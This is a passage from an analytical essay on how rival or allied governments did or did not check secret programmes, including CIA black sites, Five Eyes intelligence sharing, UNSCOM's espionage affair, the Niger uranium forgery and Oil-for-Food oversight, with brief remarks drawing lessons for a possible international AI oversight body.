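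By then the prisons were closing. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the CIA had to move prisoners out of every host country except one, because of "pressure from the host government or public revelations about the program". After the *Post*'s article, the government hosting the site code-named BLACK gave the CIA hours to close it. By March 2006 the programme was operating in one country, and in September Bush announced that the CIA had transferred fourteen prisoners to the US base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. The CIA held its last prisoner until April 2008.

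It is hard to say how much the host governments contributed to this outcome. Some of them caused problems for the CIA well before November 2005. One refused to admit a severely ill prisoner to a local hospital, which helped to close the site there, and political worries in host countries partly explain why the CIA never used two of the prisons it built. But the CIA had taken in 113 prisoners by the end of 2004 and took in only six more after that, and from early 2005 it was trying to persuade the Defense Department to accept its prisoners. The strongest pressure from a host government came after press reports had made the secret embarrassing. The committee attributes the programme's collapse to press disclosures, reduced foreign cooperation, and legal and oversight concerns.

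### The judgments from Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against members of the Council of Europe. The United States is not a member, so former prisoners could bring cases there only against the European governments that had helped the CIA.

Khalid El-Masri, a German citizen, was the first to win a judgment, though only outside the United States. Macedonian police mistook him for a terrorist, seized him at the end of 2003 and handed him to the CIA, which held him in Afghanistan for four months. His lawsuit in the United States failed because judges accepted that hearing it would expose state secrets. The CIA's inspector general found wrongdoing, but senior officials overruled his recommendation and took no action against the officer involved, explaining that the director believed "mistakes should be expected".

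| Judgment | State | What the court found it had done | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Macedonia | Held El-Masri and handed him to the CIA | €60,000 |
| July 2014 | Poland | Hosted a prison where the CIA held Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri | €100,000 each |
| February 2016 | Italy | Helped the CIA abduct an Egyptian cleric, Abu Omar, in Milan, then shielded those responsible | €70,000 to him, €15,000 to his wife |
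| May 2018 | Romania | Hosted a prison where the CIA held al-Nashiri | €100,000 |
| May 2018 | Lithuania | Hosted a prison where the CIA held Abu Zubaydah | €100,000 |

These rulings gave the victims a public finding of fact that no American court had given them, but they came between about nine and fourteen years after the events and had little consequence for the governments. Poland refused to hand over documents the judges requested. Italian courts convicted 23 Americans in their absence over the Milan abduction, but the main effect was to restrict their travel. Although the Strasbourg court had established in 2014 that the CIA had a site in Poland, the US Supreme Court refused in 2022 to let Abu Zubaydah question two former CIA contractors for a Polish criminal investigation, because their answers might confirm the site's existence.

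### Deeks on foreign checks

Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, built a general theory from events like these in *Checks and Balances from Abroad* (2016). She starts with the weakness of Congress, whose intelligence committees are small, lack technical expertise and rely on the executive for information. But the executive needs foreign help to pursue terrorists, which gives foreigners some power over it.

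She describes two ways they use that power. An "external prompt" leads the ordinary American system to act. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, complained that the NSA had monitored her phone. Deeks argues that such public complaints bring in officials, such as those at the State Department, who probably had no part in the original decision. In January 2014 President Barack Obama announced that the United States would stop monitoring the leaders of close allies unless it had a compelling national security reason. An "external check" limits the executive directly, even if Congress and the courts do nothing. Germany, for example, told its domestic intelligence service not to give the United States information that would help it find and use force against German citizens.

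Deeks calls the limits that one intelligence service places on another "peer constraints". They can work before an operation begins, while American overseers usually get involved afterwards. In Grant and Keohane's terms, they are often closer to checks than to accountability, because a government that withholds its airspace prevents an act without having to judge anyone. Deeks also expects foreign court cases to have an "observer effect", in which officials change a policy because they fear a judge will examine it.

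The secret prisons are one of her main examples. She writes that host governments withdrew their consent as they grew uncomfortable with how unconstrained the American executive was, and that the CIA therefore had to end the programme. The Senate committee's evidence supports a weaker claim. It gives public revelations as an alternative cause, and governments that feared their voters may not have objected to the CIA's conduct itself.

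Another of Deeks's examples has a similar weakness. She cites Britain's refusal to let the United States use British airspace or bases for "renditions", secret transfers of prisoners between countries, though in a footnote she points to reporting that casts doubt on this. Britain could not verify that the United States was complying. In 2008 the British government admitted that two American rendition flights had refuelled in 2002 on Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean. American officials had earlier assured London that there had been no such flights.

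Her case for a longer-term effect is stronger. In *Foreign Constraints on the Trump Administration* (2017), she discusses a draft order under which Donald Trump's officials would have considered reopening secret prisons. She thinks difficulty finding hosts was one likely reason the administration dropped the idea, since other governments had seen former hosts face years of investigations and lawsuits. But American law had also changed. In 2015 Congress limited interrogators to the army's methods, a restriction Bush had vetoed seven years earlier, so it is difficult to separate the two causes.

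Deeks returned to the subject in *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), where she asks who can act on the public's behalf when information is kept secret. The usual candidates are congressional committees, courts and leakers. She adds technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies, because the executive needs their cooperation and they can question it without revealing its secrets. Allies want accurate intelligence, since a false lead could endanger their own citizens, and they want to stay within the law in case a court later examines their part in an operation.

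Deeks acknowledges that allies have little interest in making American secrets public. They fear losing access to American intelligence if they become difficult, and some lack the means to spot a mistake. An ally may even let an error stand because it will lead the Americans to detain someone the ally dislikes. The American executive chooses what each ally sees, and allies lose their influence when the executive no longer needs them. In her earlier essay, Deeks also concedes that cooperation sometimes strengthens the executive, and that foreigners may impose values that American voters would reject.

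### The Five Eyes and the rule about shared secrets

Cooperation between governments can strengthen the executive, most visibly among the closest intelligence partners. In the Five Eyes partnership, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand divide the interception of foreign communications by region and exchange what they collect. This may give each country a way around its own laws. A service that needs a warrant to intercept someone's messages could ask a partner for them instead, because the partner's law may not require a warrant.

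The originator's consent rule makes such exchanges hard to supervise. It bars a service from passing on a secret without permission from the service that supplied it. The rule is sensible, because nobody would share a spy's identity if the recipient could tell a third country. But courts and parliaments can count as third parties too. In 2015 the German government refused to show a parliamentary inquiry the search terms that the NSA had given to Germany's foreign intelligence service, because the United States had not consented. Germany's constitutional court sided with the government the following year.

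In 2010 the British Court of Appeal ordered the publication of a summary of what American officials had told Britain about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held in secret and then sent to Guantánamo. British ministers had argued that publication would break the rule against disclosing another country's intelligence without its consent and put intelligence sharing at risk. The court ruled against them partly because an American judge had already described Mohamed's treatment in an open ruling. In 2013 Parliament barred courts from ordering this kind of disclosure of sensitive intelligence.

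The same rule can protect people, because the service that supplies a secret can attach conditions, known as caveats, to its use. Deeks cites a 2007 British parliamentary report that found the United States had honoured British caveats for twenty years. Canada's police sent the Americans inaccurate information about Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, without attaching caveats. In 2002 the United States deported him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian judicial inquiry concluded in 2006 that the Americans had very likely relied on this information.

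After Snowden's leaks, Liberty, Privacy International, Amnesty International and other groups complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases against Britain's intelligence services. They wanted to know the terms on which GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, obtained communications collected by the NSA. The government had kept the rules secret but disclosed a summary during the case. GCHQ could request unanalysed material without a British warrant in some circumstances, provided it was not deliberately getting around British law. In February 2015 the tribunal ruled that the arrangement had breached human rights law until this disclosure, because the public could not have known what safeguards existed.

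This was the tribunal's first ruling against the intelligence services since its creation in 2000, but it was narrow. The judges did not find that GCHQ had used the Americans to evade British law, and they held that the arrangement was lawful now that the summary was public. The exchanges continued, and in 2021 the Strasbourg court also accepted Britain's rules for receiving foreign intercepts, although it condemned parts of Britain's own bulk interception.

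The Canadian case is the clearer example of evasion. In 2007 a federal judge refused to authorise the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) to spy on targets abroad because he found he had no legal power to do so. In 2009 another judge, Richard Mosley, approved a narrower request to intercept the communications of Canadians abroad from inside Canada. CSIS then asked Five Eyes partners to intercept those communications as well, without telling him.

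Mosley found out only because he read the 2013 annual report of the commissioner who reviewed Canada's signals intelligence agency. The commissioner had recommended that the court receive more evidence about the agency's help to CSIS. Mosley summoned the government's lawyers, and that November he ruled that CSIS had deliberately withheld information from the court and that his warrants did not cover requests to foreign services. He also warned that once Canada's partners knew where a Canadian was, Canada could not control what they did, and they might detain or harm the person.

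An appeal court upheld his ruling in 2014. In 2015 Parliament changed the law so that judges could authorise CSIS to operate abroad, even where this broke foreign law. The partners had helped CSIS evade judicial oversight and had no reason to report it. A domestic reviewer and a domestic judge exposed the practice.

### When allies restrained and when they helped

Allies restrained a secret programme most effectively when it needed something only they could provide and could easily withdraw. A prison needs territory, so a host government could close one by asking the CIA to leave. Intelligence sharing gives an ally much less leverage, because both sides lose when it stops and the smaller partner usually loses more. In 2018, Britain's parliamentary intelligence committee reported that, on 232 occasions after 2001, British officers had kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services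 despite knowing or suspecting that a detainee was being mistreated.

Stricter law helped only when a court could enforce it. Poland, Romania and Lithuania had all signed the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits torture, before the CIA arrived. Deeks expects allies to restrain the United States as long as their laws protect people better than American law does. The three countries had such laws and hosted the prisons anyway. They became cautious after the press exposed them and lawsuits followed, so vertical accountability at home or in Strasbourg did much to produce horizontal accountability.

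While the secret held, differences between legal systems instead helped agencies avoid scrutiny. The CIA used foreign territory to keep prisoners from the Red Cross, and CSIS used foreign partners to collect what its judge had not authorised. An international AI body could give its members the same opportunity if one could run a test or surveillance project that another's law prohibited at home. The originator's consent rule could then keep the evidence from the second member's parliament.

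None of these governments was a rival of the United States. Most wanted its protection or its intelligence, and the host governments had little reason to fear that the CIA would turn the prisons against them. In this respect, they were more like the cleared legislators in Washington than the suspicious overseers whom supporters of an international AI body have in mind.

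## Rival governments and the weapons inspectors in Iraq

In the 1990s, governments that distrusted each other supervised an inspection body together. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy the weapons, but gave the nuclear work mainly to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. UNSCOM answered to the Council, where the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China each held a veto.

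### How governments staffed and supervised UNSCOM

Iraq accepted the inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. Inspectors had the right to enter any site without notice, take samples, question officials and fly over the country. Economic sanctions would remain until the UN Security Council was satisfied that Iraq had disarmed, so the inspectors' findings mattered to every government that feared Iraq or wanted to trade with it.

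Most of UNSCOM's staff were experts whom national governments lent and continued to pay, as the United Nations (2000) acknowledged when it planned a successor. Few people outside national weapons programmes would have known how to recognise a nerve-agent plant. More than 40 countries were assisting UNSCOM by January 1999, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). Its chairmen were Rolf Ekeus, a Swedish diplomat, and, from 1997, Richard Butler, an Australian. Their deputy, Charles Duelfer, was an American on secondment from the State Department, as he recalls in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000).

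Governments also gave UNSCOM intelligence, including classified American information that the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, could not see. Annan's spokesman said so in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), and added that overseeing UNSCOM was the Security Council's job. UNSCOM's chairman reported regularly to the Council, but the Council had no staff of its own in Baghdad to check what its members' experts were doing.

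The arrangement still disarmed much of Iraq. According to an expert panel's review in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999), UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and for the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. It had also uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had hidden until 1995. The panel concluded that the bulk of Iraq's forbidden programmes was gone, although important questions remained.

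### Two eavesdropping operations

Iraqi officials often hid material before inspectors arrived. UNSCOM discovered that the forces hiding the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone listening for warnings about an inspection would therefore also hear Saddam's guards.

In 1995 Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer working as an inspector, proposed that Israeli intelligence lend UNSCOM commercial radio scanners. Ekeus approved, and in 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried the scanners into Iraq and sent the recordings to Israel, Britain and the United States for decoding. In September 1996 Ekeus complained in a memo to the CIA's director that UNSCOM had carried out three such missions since January and had not received the data.

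In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that relayed the signals to the NSA. Washington let only Butler and Duelfer see the results. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, reported that Israel had provided complete transcripts, while the NSA provided partial ones. UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to inspect the raw material at NSA headquarters. Ritter, who could no longer see the results, resigned in August 1998 and accused the United States of starving UNSCOM of intelligence. American officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter, partly because the Justice Department was investigating whether he had improperly given secrets to Israel.

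UNSCOM's chairmen knew about the scanners. But the United States also ran an operation that it hid from them, according to Gellman's (1999) investigation in the *Washington Post* that March. In 1996 UNSCOM began using a chain of radio relays to send pictures to Baghdad from its cameras at distant weapons sites. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The messages were ordinary military traffic, and one inspector remarked that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

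An American official said Washington kept the operation secret because it "did not want to rely on a multinational body" that might stop operating. Gellman's sources told him that officials had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but thought discovery unlikely and the stakes high enough to justify it. The CIA reportedly told Duelfer about the operation so that UNSCOM's headquarters staff would not interfere with it. UNSCOM's director of operations, James Moore, clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge, who disclosed little about his work. Washington eventually recalled Moore, who was a US Air Force colonel. If this account is right, the US government could remove an official who was asking awkward questions about its own conduct.

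### What officials admitted

The *Post* had reported part of the scanner operation in October 1998 but withheld technical details at the US government's request, as it later withheld the names of countries that hosted CIA prisons. On 6 January 1999, the *Post* (Gellman, 1999) and the *Boston Globe* (Lynch, 1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*) reported that the inspections had helped the United States eavesdrop on Saddam's security forces. American officials at first described any intelligence they had received as a by-product of the inspectors' work, Lippman and Goshko reported the next day (1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*).

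Within two days of the first stories, officials confirmed that the United States had monitored the coded communications of Saddam's security forces intermittently for nearly three years, using equipment that inspectors had secretly installed. It passed on what was relevant to UNSCOM's work and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise the Iraqi government. Officials maintained that the purpose had always been to help the inspectors, and that the material they kept had proved of little value. UNSCOM could not check whether it had received everything relevant, because the United States controlled the data.

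Officials did not admit to the hidden antennas. In January one of them had denied placing American agents on UN teams, but spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House declined to repeat any categorical denial when Gellman interviewed them for his March article. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not say whether UNSCOM had known. Gellman relied on unnamed government employees and on documents. Ekeus found the story hard to believe because Iraqi technicians constantly took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything unusual. Butler's spokesman said he knew nothing of the matter. In private, Butler reportedly said that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

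The evidence for other allegations is thinner. *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years* (Shenon, 1999) reported Ritter's claims that CIA paramilitary officers had served on inspection teams and that a coup attempt in June 1996 had coincided with an inspection. The coincidence does not show that the inspectors were involved in the coup attempt. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, relayed an American report that some missile targets in December 1998 came from the eavesdropping. Vest and Madsen (1999) relayed the charge that countries doing business with Iraq, notably France and Russia, had also used inspectors as spies. If so, these governments had their own reasons not to ask which inspectors were working for whom.

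### What the other governments knew and did

Several governments had clues long before the newspapers did. Ekeus says that in early 1997 he told members of the Security Council that the search for weapons might also yield information useful for tracking Saddam. Around the same time, an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and reported to Tehran that the Americans might be running a listening operation from the UN's headquarters in the city. Britain intercepted his message, and in May 1997 GCHQ asked the NSA for an explanation but did not get one. Iran and Britain had the independent sources of information that rival overseers are supposed to have, but the matter stayed secret until Gellman's article appeared.

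The press got its information from American and UN officials, including Annan's advisers, who told Gellman that UNSCOM had violated its mandate. One adviser said that Annan did not want to confront the United States directly and "would like to see the news media report this". In public, Annan's spokesman said that the Secretary-General had rumours but no evidence.

Once the reports of US spying were public, governments that opposed the inspections could use them. The Irish Times' *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges* reported that Iraq's ambassador called on the Security Council to act. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) reported that officials and diplomats at the UN doubted that the inspection system or Butler would last much longer. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it, and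 Iraq refused to let them return.

On 30 January 1999 the Council approved a Canadian proposal for a review panel, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador, chaired the panel, and its members included Duelfer and Russian, Chinese and French diplomats. Its mandate was technical and it did not try to establish who had spied, but its advice did address spying directly. It recommended that inspectors serve as international civil servants, that intelligence flow only from governments to the inspectors, and that no one use the monitoring system for any purpose the Council had not set.

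In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Russia, China and France abstained, partly because they wanted easier terms for lifting the sanctions. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had led the IAEA, became its chairman and wrote its rules.

Under Blix's plan, the UN would pay the staff, who would be subject to Article 100 of the UN Charter. That article forbids UN officials to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. UNMOVIC could use experts paid by their own governments only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. UNSCOM's remaining staff on government contracts would have to compete for the new jobs. Apart from the chairman, only one office would receive intelligence from governments. It would judge how useful the intelligence was and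 share it only with people the chairman named. Staff could ask governments for clarification but could not give them intelligence in return.

These rules would have made both eavesdropping operations harder. A technician on the UN payroll has less reason to work for the NSA, and a one-way flow of information rules out inspectors recording signals for a foreign agency to decode. But UNMOVIC still needed information that only national governments had, and it had little way of knowing what they held back. An international AI body would also find it hard to avoid borrowing staff, because much of the expertise needed to test the most advanced models is in a few countries.

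De Messieres reported that some Council members, hoping to placate Iraq, pressed Blix to keep experienced arms control specialists out of the new inspection body, UNMOVIC, and that he was resisting. A government that complains about capture may want honest inspections or weak ones.

The affair mainly damaged the inspections. The Council could hardly punish a permanent member with a veto, and the United States kept whatever it had learned. But American intelligence agencies had relied heavily on the UN inspectors, and after 1998 they had no human source reporting on Iraq's forbidden weapons. Analysts expected Iraq to start rebuilding its programmes, and they read ambiguous evidence as confirmation that it had.

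### The uranium documents

Inspectors returned in November 2002, after the United States threatened war and the UN Security Council unanimously gave them stronger powers. UNMOVIC handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the IAEA again handled nuclear matters. By then American and British officials suspected that Iraq was trying to buy uranium from Niger.

Part of the evidence was a set of documents that an Italian journalist gave to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002. The journalist's source wanted €15,000 for their publication. A State Department analyst noticed that they bore the same odd stamp as a companion document, which described a military campaign against major powers by a group of countries including both Iraq and Iran. He thought such a campaign completely implausible. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence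 Assessments on Iraq* (2004) traced the State Department's doubts about the alleged uranium sale to early 2002. The department's analysts had argued that such a large shipment would be very hard to hide and that French interests controlled Niger's uranium mining. The CIA received copies of the documents in October but filed them without analysing them. In January 2003 the State Department analyst told colleagues at other agencies that the purchase agreement was probably a hoax.

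Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's nuclear inspections in Iraq, asked the Americans for their information on 6 January. They gave him copies of the documents on 4 February, with a note that they could not confirm the reports and had questions about some of the claims. The IAEA questioned the governments of Iraq and Niger, which both denied any deal. It obtained genuine correspondence from several parts of Niger's government, compared the layout, contents and signatures with those of the suspect papers, and consulted outside experts.

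The documents contained crude mistakes. Sources told CNN (2003) that the signature of Niger's president looked "childlike". Another letter, dated October 2000, was on the stationery of a military government from the 1980s and carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office 14 years earlier. On 7 March the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic (*The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*). His inspectors had needed about a month to establish this. The CIA accepted the finding four days after his report, according to Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

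American legislators had heard several versions of the claim by then.

| Date | Audience | What they heard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2002 | Congress, in a secret estimate | Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium; the State Department called reports of attempts in Africa "highly dubious" in a note some 60 pages away |
| 2 October 2002 | Senate Intelligence Committee, in a closed hearing | The CIA's deputy director did not think the African reports "very credible" |
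| 20 January 2003 | Congress, in a report from President George W. Bush | Iraq had failed to declare its attempts to acquire uranium |
| 28 January 2003 | Congress and the public, in the State of the Union address | Britain had learned that Iraq recently sought uranium from Africa |
| 27 February 2003 | Senator Carl Levin, in reply to a letter | Unconfirmed reports suggested that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger |
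| 7 March 2003 | The Security Council, in public | The documents were not authentic |

The senators on the committee therefore heard serious doubts before Congress voted on 10 and 11 October to authorise war. In the same week, the CIA's director persuaded the White House to remove the uranium claim from a speech. The public heard none of this, and the claim returned in the State of the Union address, attributed to Britain. Senators who remembered the October hearing could not quote classified testimony to challenge it. Levin wrote to the CIA the day after the address, waited four weeks and received much the same wording that the Americans had given the IAEA. The problem went beyond the uranium claim. *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004) described the committee's finding that the CIA's public paper on Iraq had exaggerated the evidence that Congress had received in secret days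 earlier.

### Who made the correction

The IAEA's own staff, not rival governments, discovered that the Niger documents were forged. Several governments had given the agency the documents. France was the best placed to expose the forgery, because French interests dominated uranium mining in Niger and France opposed the American plan for war. Yet in November 2002 a senior French official told the State Department that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium there, although none had been shipped.

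The IAEA could show that the Niger uranium documents were forged because it had its own experts, who had studied Iraq since 1991, and could question both Iraq and Niger. A State Department analyst had reached the same conclusion weeks earlier but could share it only inside the US government, while Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, could announce it to every government on the Security Council.

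The rivals helped indirectly, because their disagreement on the Council gave the United States a reason to submit its evidence to inspectors if it wanted other governments' support. Disagreement between governments also gave ElBaradei some protection. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for him but had to give way because too few members of the IAEA's board agreed. If one government had controlled the appointment, it could have removed a director who contradicted it.

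The press mattered more in the UNSCOM affair, where it published what several governments had suspected but kept quiet about. Most newspapers reported the Niger forgery only after ElBaradei announced it. *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick, 2003) appeared the next day. But the press did help force an admission in Washington. In July 2003 Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador whom the CIA had sent to Niger the year before, wrote in the *New York Times* that he had found the story highly doubtful. The White House then conceded that the claim should not have been in Bush's speech.

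By that time the United States had invaded Iraq. Nine days after ElBaradei's report, it advised him to withdraw the inspectors from Baghdad, according to a United Nations statement (2003). France and Russia could deny Council approval for the invasion, but they could not stop American troops. The uranium claim was also a small part of the case for war, which rested more on chemical and biological weapons. Even on nuclear matters, American analysts gave the inspectors little weight. When the IAEA found that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were consistent with Iraq's explanation that they were for rockets, the CIA responded with reports suggesting that Iraq was fooling the IAEA. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme.

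## The Oil-for-Food Programme and the committee that supervised it

While the weapons inspectors were working in Iraq, the Security Council maintained the economic sanctions that had blocked most of the country's trade since 1990. The sanctions caused serious hardship, and by 1995 some governments wanted to ease them. As a compromise, the Council offered to let Iraq sell oil and spend the proceeds on food, medicine and other civilian goods. A committee of all fifteen Council members would supervise the trade. Iraq exported the first oil under the Oil-for-Food Programme in December 1996, and the programme ended in 2003.

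The committee's members included the United States, Britain, Russia, China and France, which disagreed sharply over Iraq. Each received the contracts and could stop a deal on its own. Yet Saddam Hussein's government collected about $10.2 billion in illicit income during the programme. This is some evidence against the idea that governments that distrust each other make good overseers.

The figure comes from an inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, with the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swiss law professor Mark Pieth. Their report, *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth, 2005), drew on more than 1,100 interviews and twelve million pages of documents, including Iraqi ministry records that investigators could read only after Saddam's government fell.

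### Who controlled the money

Companies that bought Iraqi oil paid into an escrow account at the French bank BNP in New York, so that Iraq's government could not spend the money freely. During the programme, 248 companies bought more than $64 billion of oil. The rules set aside about two-thirds of the proceeds for civilian goods. Most of the rest was for victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and small shares covered the weapons inspections and the UN's own costs.

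Iraq, however, chose its own customers and most of its suppliers. UN officials thought it would be highly unusual for the UN to trade oil itself, and Iraq had already rejected two earlier offers. Volcker and colleagues consider this arrangement a basic flaw because it let Iraq hand out favours. Iraqi officials told them that the government steered business towards companies from Russia, France and China, whose governments were more sympathetic to ending the sanctions. Iraq also gave politicians, journalists and lobbyists "allocations" of oil, which they could pass to a trading company for a commission.

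### A veto over contracts and over inquiries

The 661 Committee, named after the Security Council resolution that imposed the sanctions, supervised the programme. It approved Iraq's oil prices, usually each month, and reviewed contracts for goods entering the country. Staff at the UN's Office of the Iraq Programme checked each goods contract's paperwork and price before circulating it to the committee's members. The contract went through unless a member objected within a set time and so put it on hold. Later the Council let the office approve ordinary goods itself, so the committee could focus on goods with possible military uses.

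The committee decided by consensus, so any one government could block a contract it found suspicious or an investigation that the other fourteen wanted. The committee's rules required it to follow up reports of sanctions violations only if they concerned illegal arms.

Rivalry also weakened the committee's staff. Its rules called for at least four independent experts to advise on oil prices. Three resigned in the programme's first few years, and a dispute between the United States and China kept the committee from agreeing on replacements. From mid-1999 to mid-2000, a Russian expert was the only overseer of Iraq's oil sales.

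### What the United States and Britain looked for

American and British officials examined contracts closely for "dual-use" goods, civilian items that Iraq might use for military purposes. A British official told the inquiry that the committee's other members avoided this work altogether. John Ruggie, a former adviser to Kofi Annan, told Congress in 2004 that members had held up several thousand of the programme's 36,000 contracts over dual-use technology but, as far as he could tell, none over price.

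Volcker and colleagues found that in 2001 and 2002 the UN office sent the committee at least seventy contracts with a note that the price looked high. The United States and Britain put only one on hold for that reason, a contract for CD-ROMs with suspiciously expensive delivery and after-sales service. The programme eventually funded sixty-two of the seventy, and Iraq had demanded kickbacks on at least forty-five.

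Some of the warnings were obvious. The UN's customs experts reported that one supplier was charging about twice the market price for computers, and that school desks in another contract cost about 50% more than in earlier ones. When they asked a third supplier to justify its prices, it cited, among other reasons, "[b]etter negotiation with the client". The office forwarded such answers without assessing them, and the inquiry found no evidence that any committee member had asked the office to look harder.

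In April 2001, a British diplomat sent the office a list of fifteen contracts with payment terms that might hide kickbacks. The UN approved fourteen of them. Suppliers fulfilled eleven, and Iraqi records show that the government had demanded kickbacks on ten of those. The diplomat's colleagues did not send the list to the whole committee because they expected it to become "yet another agenda item in limbo".

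### How a supplier hid a kickback

The method was simple. Suppose, using invented sums, that in late 2000 a company wants $1 million for a shipment of trucks. The Iraqi ministry ordering them tells the company that it must also pay a 10% "after-sales-service fee". They agree to write a price of $1.1 million into the contract.

The company submits the contract through its own government's mission to the UN. The customs experts know the ministry is allowed to buy trucks, but they don't specialise in the truck market and have thousands of other contracts to read. American and British officials check whether the army could use the trucks. If nobody objects, the contract passes. Inspectors at the border then confirm the trucks have arrived, and BNP pays the company $1.1 million from the escrow account. The company sends $100,000 to a bank account controlled by the Iraqi government.

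The company still gets the $1 million it wanted, so it has little reason to complain. The Iraqi government has turned $100,000 that it could have spent only on approved goods into money it can spend on anything. The Iraqi public bears the cost, because the escrow account now has $100,000 less for food and medicine.

Iraq also charged suppliers inflated fees for moving goods inland from its port. The two kinds of fee brought in nearly $1.6 billion. After the invasion, American defence auditors examined 759 approved contracts and judged that at least 48% were potentially overpriced, by a total of $656 million.

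### Oil surcharges and a rare success

In late 2000 Iraq began demanding that oil buyers pay it up to fifty cents a barrel outside the escrow account. Buyers could afford this only if the official price was below the market price, so Iraq proposed very low prices for December. The committee rejected these, and exports stopped for twelve days. When they resumed, established oil companies largely stayed away and little-known middlemen took their place.

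The committee's oil experts reported the surcharge and explained how the middlemen could pay it. The United States proposed limiting sales to established, creditworthy companies. Russia, which had more buyers in the programme than any other country, maintained that there was no proof of a surcharge, and the proposal failed. Iraqi records later showed that companies had paid more than $52 million in surcharges at Iraq's embassy in Moscow alone.

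In October 2001 the United States and Britain got around the deadlock by withholding approval of each month's oil prices until after the ships had loaded, when they could set the price at what the oil was worth. Russia and China objected, but under the consensus rule no price could take effect without American and British agreement. The middlemen's profits shrank, surcharge income fell, and Iraq dropped the surcharge in September 2002.

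The best evidence in this case for the value of suspicious overseers is that two governments acted on their suspicions and made a fraud less profitable, despite opposition from other members. But fewer companies chose to buy under the new pricing, and the programme's oil sales fell from 620 million barrels in 2001 to about 462 million in 2002, which left less money for civilian goods.

### Smuggling to the neighbours

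Most of the illicit income came from oil that Iraq sold outside the programme. The UN's border inspectors checked only cargo that the programme had financed, so trucks carrying smuggled oil could pass uninspected. But the committee was responsible for monitoring the sanctions as well as the programme.

| Source of income, 1997–2003 | Amount | The committee's response |
|---|---|---|
| Oil sold to Jordan | $3.4 billion | "Took note" of Jordan's imports without approving or stopping them |
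| Oil sold to Syria | $3.1 billion | Could not agree to send Syria a letter of inquiry |
| Oil sold to Turkey | $0.8 billion | Put off Turkey's request for permission for several years, then dropped it from the agenda |
| Oil sold to Egypt and private traders | $1.1 billion | Diplomacy and naval patrols reduced smuggling by sea, but not by land |
| Kickbacks on civilian goods | $1.6 billion | Discussed them at a few meetings in 2001 and took no action |
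| Surcharges on oil | $0.2 billion | Warned buyers, but could not agree on further measures |

These figures, from Volcker and colleagues, overstate the cash that reached Baghdad. Iraq traded much of the smuggled oil for goods or used it to repay debts, and received about $3.2 billion of the $8.4 billion as cash. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites a 2004 CIA investigation that put smuggling income at $10.9 billion. The difference probably comes from the years covered, since the Volcker inquiry's total is about $11 billion if it includes sales from 1991 to 1996.

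Syria is the clearest example of how a member could use the consensus rule to protect itself. In November 2000 it reopened an old pipeline from Iraq, which newspapers reported widely. The committee discussed the pipeline but could not agree on how to respond. In 2002 Syria took one of the Security Council's rotating seats, which also put it on the 661 Committee, where it could block any inquiry into its own trade.

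### Why the members kept quiet

The members were rivals, but each had something to lose from a thorough investigation. Russian companies had the largest share of the oil contracts, and French and Chinese companies also did well. France did join Britain in proposing tighter registration rules for oil buyers, and French officials told the inquiry that they had supported the American proposals against kickbacks. But France had learned in November 2000 that Iraq's trade minister was asking companies at a Baghdad trade fair for 10% kickbacks. According to information the inquiry could not confirm, China saw kickbacks as a legal matter between Iraq and its suppliers.

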